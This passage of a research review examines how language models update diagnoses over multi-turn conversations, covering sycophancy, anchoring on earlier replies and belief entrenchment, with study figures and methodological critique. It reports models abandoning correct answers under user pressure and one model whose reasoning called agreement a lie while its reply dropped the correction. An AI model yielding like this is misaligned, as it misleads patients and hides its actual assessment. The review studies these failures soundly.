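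The method can underestimate or overestimate sycophancy. A prompt that mentions only Emma's opinion may hint at what the user thinks, as Atwell and colleagues expected, so some of the shift toward Emma could be sycophancy too. Emma is also a poor stand-in for a user with a headache, who can feel the pain when she can't, so some of the user-specific shift could be justified. None of the tasks were medical; they covered negotiations, debates, moral judgments and local customs.

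Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior and likelihoods, then calculated the posterior those numbers imply. When GPT-4o-mini's estimate was already above that posterior, adding the user's opinion increased its typical error by about 10 percentage points. When the estimate was below it, the opinion reduced the error by about as much. The first result is almost guaranteed by arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high increases its error. The second shows that accuracy scores can mislead, because agreeing with the user can make a model that underreacts to evidence look well calibrated.

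Another way to isolate deference is to keep evidence out of the user's message. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. The user sounded sceptical in some prompts and convinced in others, and AI judges removed any prompt that contained new evidence. Other AI judges then estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. A score of 20 means that, in log-odds, the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's.

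Eight flagship models tested in August 2026 scored from 1 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 16. Every model scored higher, between 17 and 70, when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Asking a chatbot to write to one's doctor about one's probable brain tumour is a request of this kind. The test used single messages, so it couldn't measure deference that builds up over several turns.

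### A patient with a wrong self-diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, studied conversations in which the patient has already settled on an answer. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The neutral patient described the case fully and evenly. The biased patient believed whichever of the three wrong options GPT-4o-mini had picked as the most plausible mistake. This patient held to the belief throughout, stressing the facts that fitted it and playing down, but not omitting, those that contradicted it.

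Six models from 2024 each talked with both patients for three rounds, without seeing the original case, and then chose one of the four options. With the neutral patient, accuracy stayed within 6 points of what the same model scored on the plain exam question, so the conversation alone did little harm. With the biased patient it fell by 7 to 39 points. Zuo and colleagues also tried passing the finished transcript to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, for the final diagnosis. The last column of the table gives the difference between o1-mini's accuracy on the neutral transcripts and on the biased ones:

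| Model talking to the patient | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, biased patient | Fall in points | Fall when o1-mini diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 5.5 |

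GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the option the patient believed in about 61% of all cases, which accounted for 81% of its errors. It therefore wasn't guessing at random, even though its 25% accuracy is what random guessing would produce. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the least affected model, 46.7% of errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the one-third that would match if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, because the patient always believed the most tempting wrong option, which models would choose more often than the others even without the patient's suggestion. A higher baseline would matter little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because 81% is so far above one-third, but it could matter for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

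Some of the fall may be rational. Although the patient in this experiment was always wrong, real patients are sometimes right, so a model can reasonably count a self-diagnosis as weak evidence. Suppose it puts the correct diagnosis at 55% and the patient's at 45%, and gives the self-diagnosis a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The patient's diagnosis then rises to about 55%, and the model loses the point despite reasoning sensibly. This can happen only in close cases, so it can't plausibly account for a fall of 39 points.

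A larger problem is that the biased patient both stated a belief and slanted the description to fit it. A model with no tendency to agree with users could still be misled by the slant. Zuo and colleagues describe the effect as a mixture of framing, anchoring on the self-diagnosis and perhaps sycophancy. To separate these, they would have needed one patient who gave the slanted description without stating a belief, and another who stated the belief but described the case evenly. They also note that a patient this stubborn is a stress test, and that ordinary patients are likely to have less effect.

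Some evidence suggests that wording alone has a smaller effect when the model can check the facts. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in opposite ways, such as whether it works or whether it doesn't. The two answers supported the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the models answered a positively worded question twice, so the wording accounts for only about four points of disagreement. The effect grew in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view.

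Zuo and colleagues tried several remedies with the biased patient. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects improved every model's accuracy, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Asking them to separate objective data from subjective content before deciding made four of the six models worse. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't help, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy fell by another 13.3 points. This would make sense if the patient's belief had already become the model's most probable answer, since a model with less randomness chooses that answer more often.

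Having o1-mini make the diagnosis from the other models' transcripts raised accuracy with the biased patient by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and lowered it by one point for GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues calculate that this recovered roughly 90% to 140% of the accuracy those five had lost. But part of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, which also raised scores with the neutral patient. The patient's belief still lowered o1-mini's accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points (last column of the table), compared with about 2 points (from 87.2% to 85.1%) when o1-mini conducted the conversation itself. This is probably because the other models' transcripts contained replies that had already gone along with the patient.

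### Suggestions without evidence

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the slanted description and the stated belief. In their "stick-or-switch" test, a model first chooses between the correct answer to a medical question and one wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, the user asks it to consider another wrong answer and say whether it will stick or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out. The user never gives a reason for suggesting an answer.

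The main measure works like a survival rate in medicine:

survival at turn T = cases in which the model chose the right answer at every turn up to T ÷ all cases

A model survives a case only if it chooses correctly at every turn, so small risks of error add up. A model with a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of three turns survives 73% of the time. Guo and colleagues compared the survival rate after the last option with the model's accuracy when it saw all the options at once. Across 17 models and three sets of questions, survival was lower by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points. On difficult cases from the *JAMA* family of medical journals, GPT-5.2 fell only from 78.5% to 76.2%, while GPT-4o fell from 69.2% to 52.5% and Llama 3.1 70B from 67.2% to 37.8%.

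Models did worse when the right response was to reject every suggested answer. Guo and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" and again had the user suggest wrong answers one at a time. GPT-5.2 kept choosing "none of the above" to the end in only 49.0% of the *JAMA* cases, which they report as a loss of 29.5 points. The size of that loss is doubtful because the starting abstention rates listed for all 17 models match the starting accuracies in the other test to the decimal, which looks like a copying error. The final rates don't depend on the starting rates, and 49.0% is far below the 76.2% of cases in which GPT-5.2 kept a correct answer. A person whose headache has no clear cause is in a similar position if they ask about one disease after another.

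Resisting a user's suggestion is only good if the suggestion is wrong, so Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model that had rejected one wrong answer would switch when the user then suggested the right one. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 switched to right suggestions 93% of the time and to wrong ones 20% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 94% and 53%. Qwen 3 32B switched 47% of the time in both cases, so users could not tell from its agreement whether a suggestion was correct. Guo and colleagues call this "blind switching" and attribute it to training that rewards agreeable answers.

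Random choice seems to explain the Qwen 3 results more simply than deference to the user does, though deference is plausible for some other models. On questions with four options, the three larger Qwen 3 models kept the right answer to the end about 13% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from a coin toss at each of the three turns. They kept "none of the above" about as often. Deference should at least produce a preference for switching.

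The survival measure also can't separate deference from ordinary unreliability. A slightly uncertain model will sometimes get one of three separate comparisons wrong, even if it would have ranked all the options correctly together. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues could have run each comparison in a new conversation, with no earlier answer to give up and no user asking whether to switch. The question may also prompt models to change their answers, because people seldom ask "would you like to switch?" about an answer they are happy with.

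### Insistence and sympathy in current models

Newer tests use a simulated user who reacts to what the model says. One medical example, described by Guo and colleagues, is *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In this study, the user disputed a single claim with more pressure at every turn, and the researchers compared how readily a model gave up correct and incorrect first answers. A model that abandons both equally often is yielding to pressure, while one that mostly abandons its errors may be reconsidering.

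Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, kept up the pressure for as many as 25 turns. One of their tests used 100 questions that contain a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. An AI playing the user held to the assumption, never conceded anything, and found a new argument each time. Tang and colleagues counted a collapse only when the model stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. By the fifth turn, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 42%, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51%. By the last turn, the figures were 65%, 74%, 92% and 97%. (They include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model was wrong from the start.)

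Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning a model wrote before its reply, it still contained the correct position in 83% of DeepSeek's and Gemini's collapses on these questions and 50% of Claude's. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. The model can't have been persuaded here, so sycophancy is the natural explanation. The model's position weakened most often after emotional appeals, in 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. This is relevant to frightened patients, although few of them would dispute every answer for 25 turns.

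A frightened patient also complicates tests of sycophancy, because a good reply should respond to the fear. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that some tests count any acknowledgment of a user's feelings as yielding, while others count any change of answer. If a chatbot replies, "With your aunt's history, I can see why this is frightening, but a tumour is still unlikely," it has acknowledged the fear without changing its estimate. A test that penalises that acknowledgment would reward a colder model that was no more accurate.

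Pulipaka and colleagues therefore give each conversation two separate scores, one for whether the model's judgments follow the evidence and one for whether it responds properly to what the user shared. A simulated user sends five messages in each of 500 invented situations, covering health, work, relationships and other everyday subjects. Of eight recent models, Grok 4.6 failed the fewest sycophancy scenarios (26.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the most (64.4%), while GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. These figures overstate the rate in everyday use because Pulipaka and colleagues built every scenario twice and, when only one version made another model fail, kept that one.

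Of the failures the AI judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed most of them. The most common failure was giving up a supported position because the user insisted, which happened in a third of the sycophancy scenarios on average. No model broke the rule that it should revise its position when the user supplies real evidence, but that rule doesn't cover revising too far, so models may still have done that.

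The two scores often moved in opposite directions. An instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But failures to respond properly to the user rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9% for Gemini without making either model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The trade-off supports their objection to tests with a single score, on which the colder models would have looked like a clear improvement.

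### Inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry a user's opinion. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions that each model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They ran every question with and without the opinion, then copied internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to find where this restored the correct answer.

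In Llama 3.1 8B, copying started to have an effect around layer 12, but the model's answer didn't begin to settle until layer 17. The opinion is therefore present before the model retrieves an answer, and influences which one it retrieves. A few heads carry the opinion, and switching them off removed most of the agreement while barely affecting accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

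Eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same when the user gave the opinion in a second turn, or described the answer without naming it. When the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), only four were the same, and some of the new heads appeared to suppress the model's original answer. Agreeing with a diagnosis and backing down when questioned may therefore be partly separate processes, so a fix for one may not fix the other.

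Chen and colleagues had small models answer in one word or one letter, without reasoning first. That may be why their account differs from the one in *SPINE*, where the correct answer often still appeared in the model's reasoning and was missing only from the reply. Chen and colleagues' main experiments also tested only the user's own opinion. If the same heads also carried Emma's opinion, they would be carrying opinions in general, and switching the heads off would remove useful evidence along with the sycophancy.

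### When the user only adds facts

The user in the invented headache conversation mentions morning pain, an aunt and a dropped cup, but never says "I think it's a tumour". In nearly all the experiments above, the user states or presses a view, or names a candidate answer, so those experiments don't measure this case directly. Sycophancy could still contribute, because a model can infer what the user fears from the facts they choose to mention.

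Agreement with the user can't be the whole explanation, because models also shift too far when there is no user to agree with, as they did when Feng and colleagues added misleading findings to case reports. The models Jhang tested also shifted a lot in response to single sentences that expressed no opinion.

The scores from Botas and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the user's inferred view could shift a model's answer. Suppose the correct estimate for a tumour is 20%, as in the worked example, and the choice of facts makes the user seem 50% sure of a tumour instead of 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a score of 7, would raise its estimate to about 23%, and GLM-5.2, with a score of 28, to about 32%. If the user said outright that they were 95% sure, GLM-5.2 would reach about 51%, making a tumour the most likely explanation.

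This estimate extrapolates from single messages about public controversies to a private worry spread over several turns. A model may also defer more to someone describing their own body. But an unstated fear would have to affect the answer far more than it does in those tests to move it from 20% to the 99% that a neglected base rate or exaggerated evidence can produce.

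## Do a model's earlier answers hold back its later ones?

A chatbot's only record of its earlier conclusions is usually the text of the conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model everything written so far, including the model's own replies, and the model continues from there. When the user mentions the dropped cup, the model receives four messages from the user and three of its own replies, the last of which ranks a brain tumour second.

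The model based its earlier replies on facts that are still in the conversation, so those replies add no evidence about the user's headache and should not change its next estimate. Anchoring on them can cause two errors. If an earlier "this could be a tumour" raises the next estimate, the model has in effect counted the morning pain and the aunt twice. If an earlier "this is probably tension headache" lowers it, the model has given the new facts too little weight.

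### Removing the earlier replies

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work by splitting ordinary tasks into pieces. One task asked how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user first asked only how long it would take until Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then supplied one fact per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and arithmetic, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole task at once. When the same pieces were listed as bullet points in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the tasks lost little information.

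Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues simulated each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores on the good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two messages were enough to cause the problem. Models often offered a complete solution too early, guessing at the missing facts, and then relied on those guesses in later answers.

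One of their comparisons suggests that the earlier conversation itself lowered GPT-4o's score. In some runs, the simulated user ended by repeating every fact in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the repetition, but it scored 90.9% when the list of facts was the only message it received. It had all the facts in one place either way, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from what preceded the list, much of which was GPT-4o's own attempts.

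Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was almost the same whether the replacement was short (0.069) or as long as the original reply (0.068), so the benefit doesn't come from shortening the conversation.

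Earlier replies can have a small effect on average but a large one in particular conversations. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates the harm from earlier replies. The conversations were chosen because they had gone badly, and each had about six chances to improve, so some would have improved on a rerun with nothing replaced.

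Models make the same kind of error in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge, which flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 turns for mistakes carried over from earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for code using one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method, but the new code kept a setting from the old one. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and retested 96 of the flagged turns. The judge found no carried-over mistakes in the new replies. This is partly true by definition, since a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in the conversation. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", which suggests that a model treats whatever text replaces its replies as its own work.

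Earlier replies can also be useful, such as when the user refers back to one by saying "the second one is not working". In the same conversations, removing all the replies made the answers slightly worse, but replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often improved the answers.

### An earlier estimate in intensive care

Unlike these experiments, Zeng and Zhang's *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* measures how strongly a model's earlier probability estimate affects its later one. It uses hospital records from 1,000 intensive-care patients who later needed a ventilator and 1,000 who did not, matched by age, sex and hospital unit. A model read each patient's measurements at up to four points in the first 24 hours and each time estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next day. In one condition it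 saw only the current data, and in the other it also saw its previous assessment, which included the estimated risk and the evidence for and against.

For all eight open models tested, the average error was 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points larger with the earlier assessment in view. Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, had the largest increase, and its error grew in 46% of the later assessments and shrank in 30%. Larger models were not consistently better. Results were almost the same when Qwen3-8B predicted which patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

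This comparison is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks. Seeing the earlier assessment raised Qwen3-8B's estimates overall (the 9.5-point rise mentioned earlier), and the correct answer was "no ventilator within a day" in more than half of the cases, so anything that raised all the estimates would increase the error more often than reduce it. The model was also barely better than chance at the task. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient about 54% of the time.

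A controlled test avoids both problems. Zeng and Zhang kept the current data fixed and changed only the number in the earlier assessment, which gave no reasons. They set it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. When it went from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-8B's new estimate rose by 26.2 points, or about 3 points for every 10-point increase. For the blood-pressure drugs, the rise was 24.5 points.

The model's estimate should probably have barely shifted. The current data summarised the previous 24 hours, and every assessment took place within 24 hours of admission, so the current data included almost everything the earlier assessment was based on. Still, the model did not simply use the earlier number as its starting point. Moving a starting point from 10% to 90% multiplies its odds by 81, and under Bayes' rule this would multiply the final odds by the same factor. A 26-point rise, for example from 37% to 63%,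 multiplies them by about 3.

Zeng and Zhang also did the reverse, keeping the earlier assessment fixed and changing the new evidence. They made the patient's breathing worse or better by matched amounts. A "subtle" change moved the breathing rate by 4 breaths a minute, blood oxygen by 2 points and extra oxygen by 1 litre a minute. A "strong" change moved them by 14 breaths, 7 points and 4 litres.

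| Size of the change | Estimate when breathing got worse | Estimate when breathing got better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

An earlier estimate clearly doesn't stop the model from changing its next one. Sixteen points is a large response to a subtle change, although the study has no correct figure to compare it with. Bad news also moved the estimate more than good news, partly because a risk of 20%, for example, can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, the imbalance reversed slightly for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence.

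Physical limits may explain some of the remaining imbalance. A patient whose blood oxygen is 97% can lose 7 points but gain only 3, and the experiment capped changes at plausible values. The "strong" improvement was therefore often weaker than the "strong" deterioration. The imbalance was largest for these strong changes.

Uninformative messages had little effect. Telling Qwen3-8B that there were no new measurements left its estimate unchanged. Repeating the old measurements changed the estimate in only 3% of cases, and the average change across all cases was 0.7 points. The models that Feng and colleagues tested were less steady. But Qwen3-8B could copy its previous estimate, which was in its context, so anchoring may have kept the estimate steady.

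Zeng and Zhang tried three remedies on the same model, and two of them reduced the pull toward its earlier number without making its answers more accurate. Telling the model to assess the current data before looking at its earlier assessment reduced the pull by 1.4 points but left the errors about as large. Warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date reduced the pull by 1.3 points and made the errors slightly larger.

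The third remedy was a rule outside the model. It kept the estimate made with the earlier assessment only if, among seven patient measurements, at least two more agreed with the direction of the shift than disagreed. Otherwise it used the estimate from the current data alone. Of the changed estimates that the rule kept, 47% made the error worse, compared with 60% without the rule. But the rule kept the earlier assessment's influence in only 5.6% of cases, and the average error was no lower than if the model had never seen an earlier assessment.

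All the controlled tests and remedies used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. It is a small model, so the 26-point figure may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

### What remains after a correction

Sometimes a new message shows outright that the model misunderstood. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes this is a board meeting. When the user explains that it is an engineering review of a failed launch, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

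Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks of this kind. They kept the information the same and changed the order in which it arrived:

| What the model received | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| The clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| The ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

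Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first and the clarification came last. A simple preference for the latest message should have helped them in this condition, but Lin and colleagues don't rule out other effects of order.

They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge how much of the discarded interpretation survived in the final answer, with 0 meaning none. The average was 0.13 for writing, 0.14 for planning and 0.26 for coding. An early assumption can shape a program's whole structure, while a wrong tone is easier to edit out. In the coding tasks, models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but acted on it only 86.4% of the time. These traces can't account for most of the failures, because the scores are low and the models failed on about four tasks in ten or more even with the full request.

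In the rollback test, the model was told after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the trace score fell from 0.10 to zero. The sample was small. If each condition had 40 conversations, which would fit the percentages, successes rose from 7 to 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lin and colleagues present the test as a check on the mechanism and do not recommend the instruction as a general fix.

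Another result is relevant to a differential. When Lin and colleagues had models keep a list of several possible interpretations, the trace score rose to 1.03, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary conversation. Listing the alternatives evidently doesn't ensure that a model drops the ones that the user has ruled out. (Some of the increase may just reflect answers that mention every item on the list.)

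With the memo, the board meeting should disappear from the answer once the user has explained which review they meant. A diagnosis is different because a new symptom seldom rules out a disease completely, so a model that still mentions a tumour after reassuring news may be right to do so. Traces of an earlier diagnosis are an error only if they lead the model to treat it as more likely than the evidence supports.

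### Reasoning that confirms its starting point

Anchoring can also occur within a single answer, when a model reasons at length and ends up more convinced of what it thought at the start. He and colleagues measure this with the Martingale Score. They take a model's belief at the beginning of a stretch of reasoning and its belief at the end, and fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief + error

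The score is the slope M, which the martingale property implies should be zero for a rational reasoner. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will, on average, rise by 5 percentage points more (or fall by 5 points less) than one that starts at 30%. He and colleagues call this pattern *belief entrenchment*.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. On forecasting questions, higher values of M went with less accurate predictions. But when two copies of a model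 debated a forecasting question, M never differed reliably from zero.

Some of the positive scores could have a less worrying explanation. People often open an argument cautiously and state their conclusion firmly at the end, and models learn from what people write. If a model is 80% sure throughout but its first sentences sound only 60% sure, the judge will record a rise in confidence even though the model's confidence didn't change.

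Augenblick and Rabin showed that a reasoner who moves too much tends to move back toward 50%, which would make the score, M, negative, whereas entrenchment makes it positive. A model with both faults could therefore score zero, and a model with a positive score may still overreact at times. He and colleagues studied only a model's own reasoning and left its response to new outside evidence for future work. For a rare disease, this kind of entrenchment would at first be protective, because a belief that starts low would tend to stay low.

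### Early answers that models later correct

The best evidence that models can change an early answer comes from *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its test, MINT, splits 1,035 medical exam cases into pieces and gives a model one piece at a time. The model gets the question and answer options at the start, with an instruction to wait until it has enough information. It can then wait, answer, or change an earlier answer.

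The 11 models tested tended to answer early, with more than 55% of first answers coming within the first two turns. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7% of cases.

Many of these early answers were wrong, but the stronger models usually corrected them. The table shows results for the 600 cases from the largest source, as percentages of the cases in which a model gave an answer:

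| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Right with the whole case at once | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 30.9 | 3.5 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2 | 29.8 | 53.3 | 9.6 | 16.0 |

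Fang and colleagues report that commercial models corrected wrong answers up to 10.6 times as often as they abandoned right ones. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-3B, abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. Any competent reasoner should have a high ratio, because each new piece of an exam case tends to point to the right answer. The final scores are more informative. GPT-5-mini finished within a point of its single-turn accuracy, so its early mistakes had almost no effect on its final score. Claude's final score makes it look better than it was, because it never answered 21.7% of these cases.

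Fang and colleagues also ran the cases with the question withheld until the end, so that a model had no early answer to influence its final one. Med42-v2-70B then scored 79.0%, compared with 68.3% when it had answered early. GPT-5-mini scored 95.0% and 94.8%, respectively. If the difference measures anchoring, anchoring lowered the medical model's score by about 11 points and had almost no effect on GPT-5-mini's.

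These results seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, where answering early did lasting damage. But in their test a diagnosis ended the case, so the model couldn't revise it as it could in MINT. MINT also made revision unusually easy. The instructions named "change" as one of the three possible actions, and each reply contained only an option and a confidence level, with no explanation. A chatbot, by contrast, writes several paragraphs supporting its answer and rereads them at the next turn.

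The results can also be reconciled with the intensive-care study. Suppose the complete case justifies 95% confidence in the correct diagnosis, but the model gives a 30% weight to its earlier estimate of 20%. Its new estimate will be about 73%, more than 20 points too low, but it will still choose the right diagnosis. A test that records only the chosen answer will miss anchoring of this size whenever the last facts are decisive, which they seldom are in an ordinary conversation about headaches.

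### How an overshoot could stick

Overshooting and anchoring can happen in sequence. A striking detail moves the model's answer too far, and the new answer is then hard to correct. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence on misleading details, so what follows is an inference from separate results.

In the worked example, a model that treats each likelihood ratio as 10 instead of 3 estimates a 50% chance of a tumour after three details, when the correct figure is 2.6%. Suppose the user then reports that a neurologist examined them and found nothing wrong, and that this result is ten times as likely with tension headache as with a tumour (an invented ratio). The correct estimate falls to 0.3%. If the model now weighs every fact correctly but gives 30% of the weight to its previous answer, roughly what Zeng and Zhang measured, its estimate will be 15%. If the next two messages add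 nothing new, its estimate will fall to 5% and then 2%.

So a pull of this strength would delay the recovery by a few turns without preventing it. The error would last only if something kept renewing it. The model could keep giving the original details too much weight each time it rereads them. Its replies could also add to the error, since a reply that explains why morning pain and clumsiness fit a tumour gives the next reply an argument to build on as well as a number. And if good news moves estimates less than bad news, as in the intensive-care test, the model's estimate would fall more slowly than it rose.

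The user's details alone could keep a model's estimate too high, so an estimate that stays high doesn't prove that the model's earlier answer is the cause. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, misleading findings had lasting effects even on models that had not yet offered a diagnosis.

The closest thing to a direct test counts against the combined account. Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to the beginning, middle or end of 249 MINT cases. When the results came first, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately afterwards in 75% of cases, so they were certainly a striking detail. But its final accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 96.8% when the results came last, and the other three models did at least as well with early results as with late ones. However, the laboratory results were genuine evidence and usually pointed toward the right diagnosis, which a detail like a dropped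 cup mostly doesn't do.

A proper test would use a striking but weak detail, followed by a fact that almost rules out the rare disease. The experimenter would run each conversation in three versions that differ only in the model's reply to the striking detail. One version would keep a reply that puts the tumour first, and the others would replace it with either "Acknowledged" or a reply that puts tension headache first. If the combined account is right, the model's estimate of the chance of a tumour should stay highest in the version with the tumour reply, even after the reassuring fact. Two other results would refute the account. If the three estimates are equally close to the correct figure, the overshoot doesn't last. If they are all too high by the same amount, the model is still overweighting the detail, but not because of its earlier answer.

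## Do the likelier explanations stay in view as the conversation goes on?

By the fourth turn of the headache conversation, the model lists a brain tumour first. Tension headache may still be second, in which case the user can ask about it. But the reply may no longer mention it, and the user may not think of it without seeing it there.

A common explanation can drop out of view in three ways. The model can rank it lower on its list of possible diagnoses, or remove it from the list. The model can also keep mentioning it, but the user doesn't take it up and leaves the conversation thinking only of a rare explanation, such as a tumour.

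A model is sometimes right to rank the common explanation lower, because strong enough evidence should put the rare one first. Leaving the common explanation out entirely is harder to justify. In the worked example, it still has a probability of about 31% when the rare one first overtakes it.

Scoring only the final answer doesn't show whether the likelier explanations stayed in view. Suppose the true cause is tension headache and the model answers "brain tumour". It scores zero whether it gave tension headache a 40% probability or had stopped considering it. If it answers "tension headache", it gets full marks even if the user leaves convinced of a tumour. And when the patient does have a tumour, a model that dropped every alternative after the first clue scores as well as one that weighed them all.

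### Losing first place

One way to distinguish a fall in rank from a disappearance is to compare how often the right diagnosis comes first with how often it appears anywhere in a short list. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, did this with simulated consultations in which GPT-4.1 played every role. The "doctor" talked with a "patient" for ten turns and could then consult a "specialist" for up to five more. At a turn where the doctor's leading diagnosis shifted sharply, another copy of GPT-4.1 suggested that it consider a particular medical category, which could be right or wrong. The table shows what wrong suggestions did in 25 cases:

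| When the wrong suggestion came | Right diagnosis first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 60% | 68% | 72% |
| While talking with the patient | 32% | 64% | 72% |
| While consulting the specialist | 40% | 72% | 80% |
| At both stages | 40% | 72% | 84% |

A wrong suggestion during the patient's turns cut the number of cases in which the doctor ranked the right diagnosis first from 15 to 8. But the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top five in 18 cases either way. So in most of the seven additional cases where the doctor's final answer was wrong, it had probably just moved the right diagnosis down its list, which the final answer alone doesn't show.

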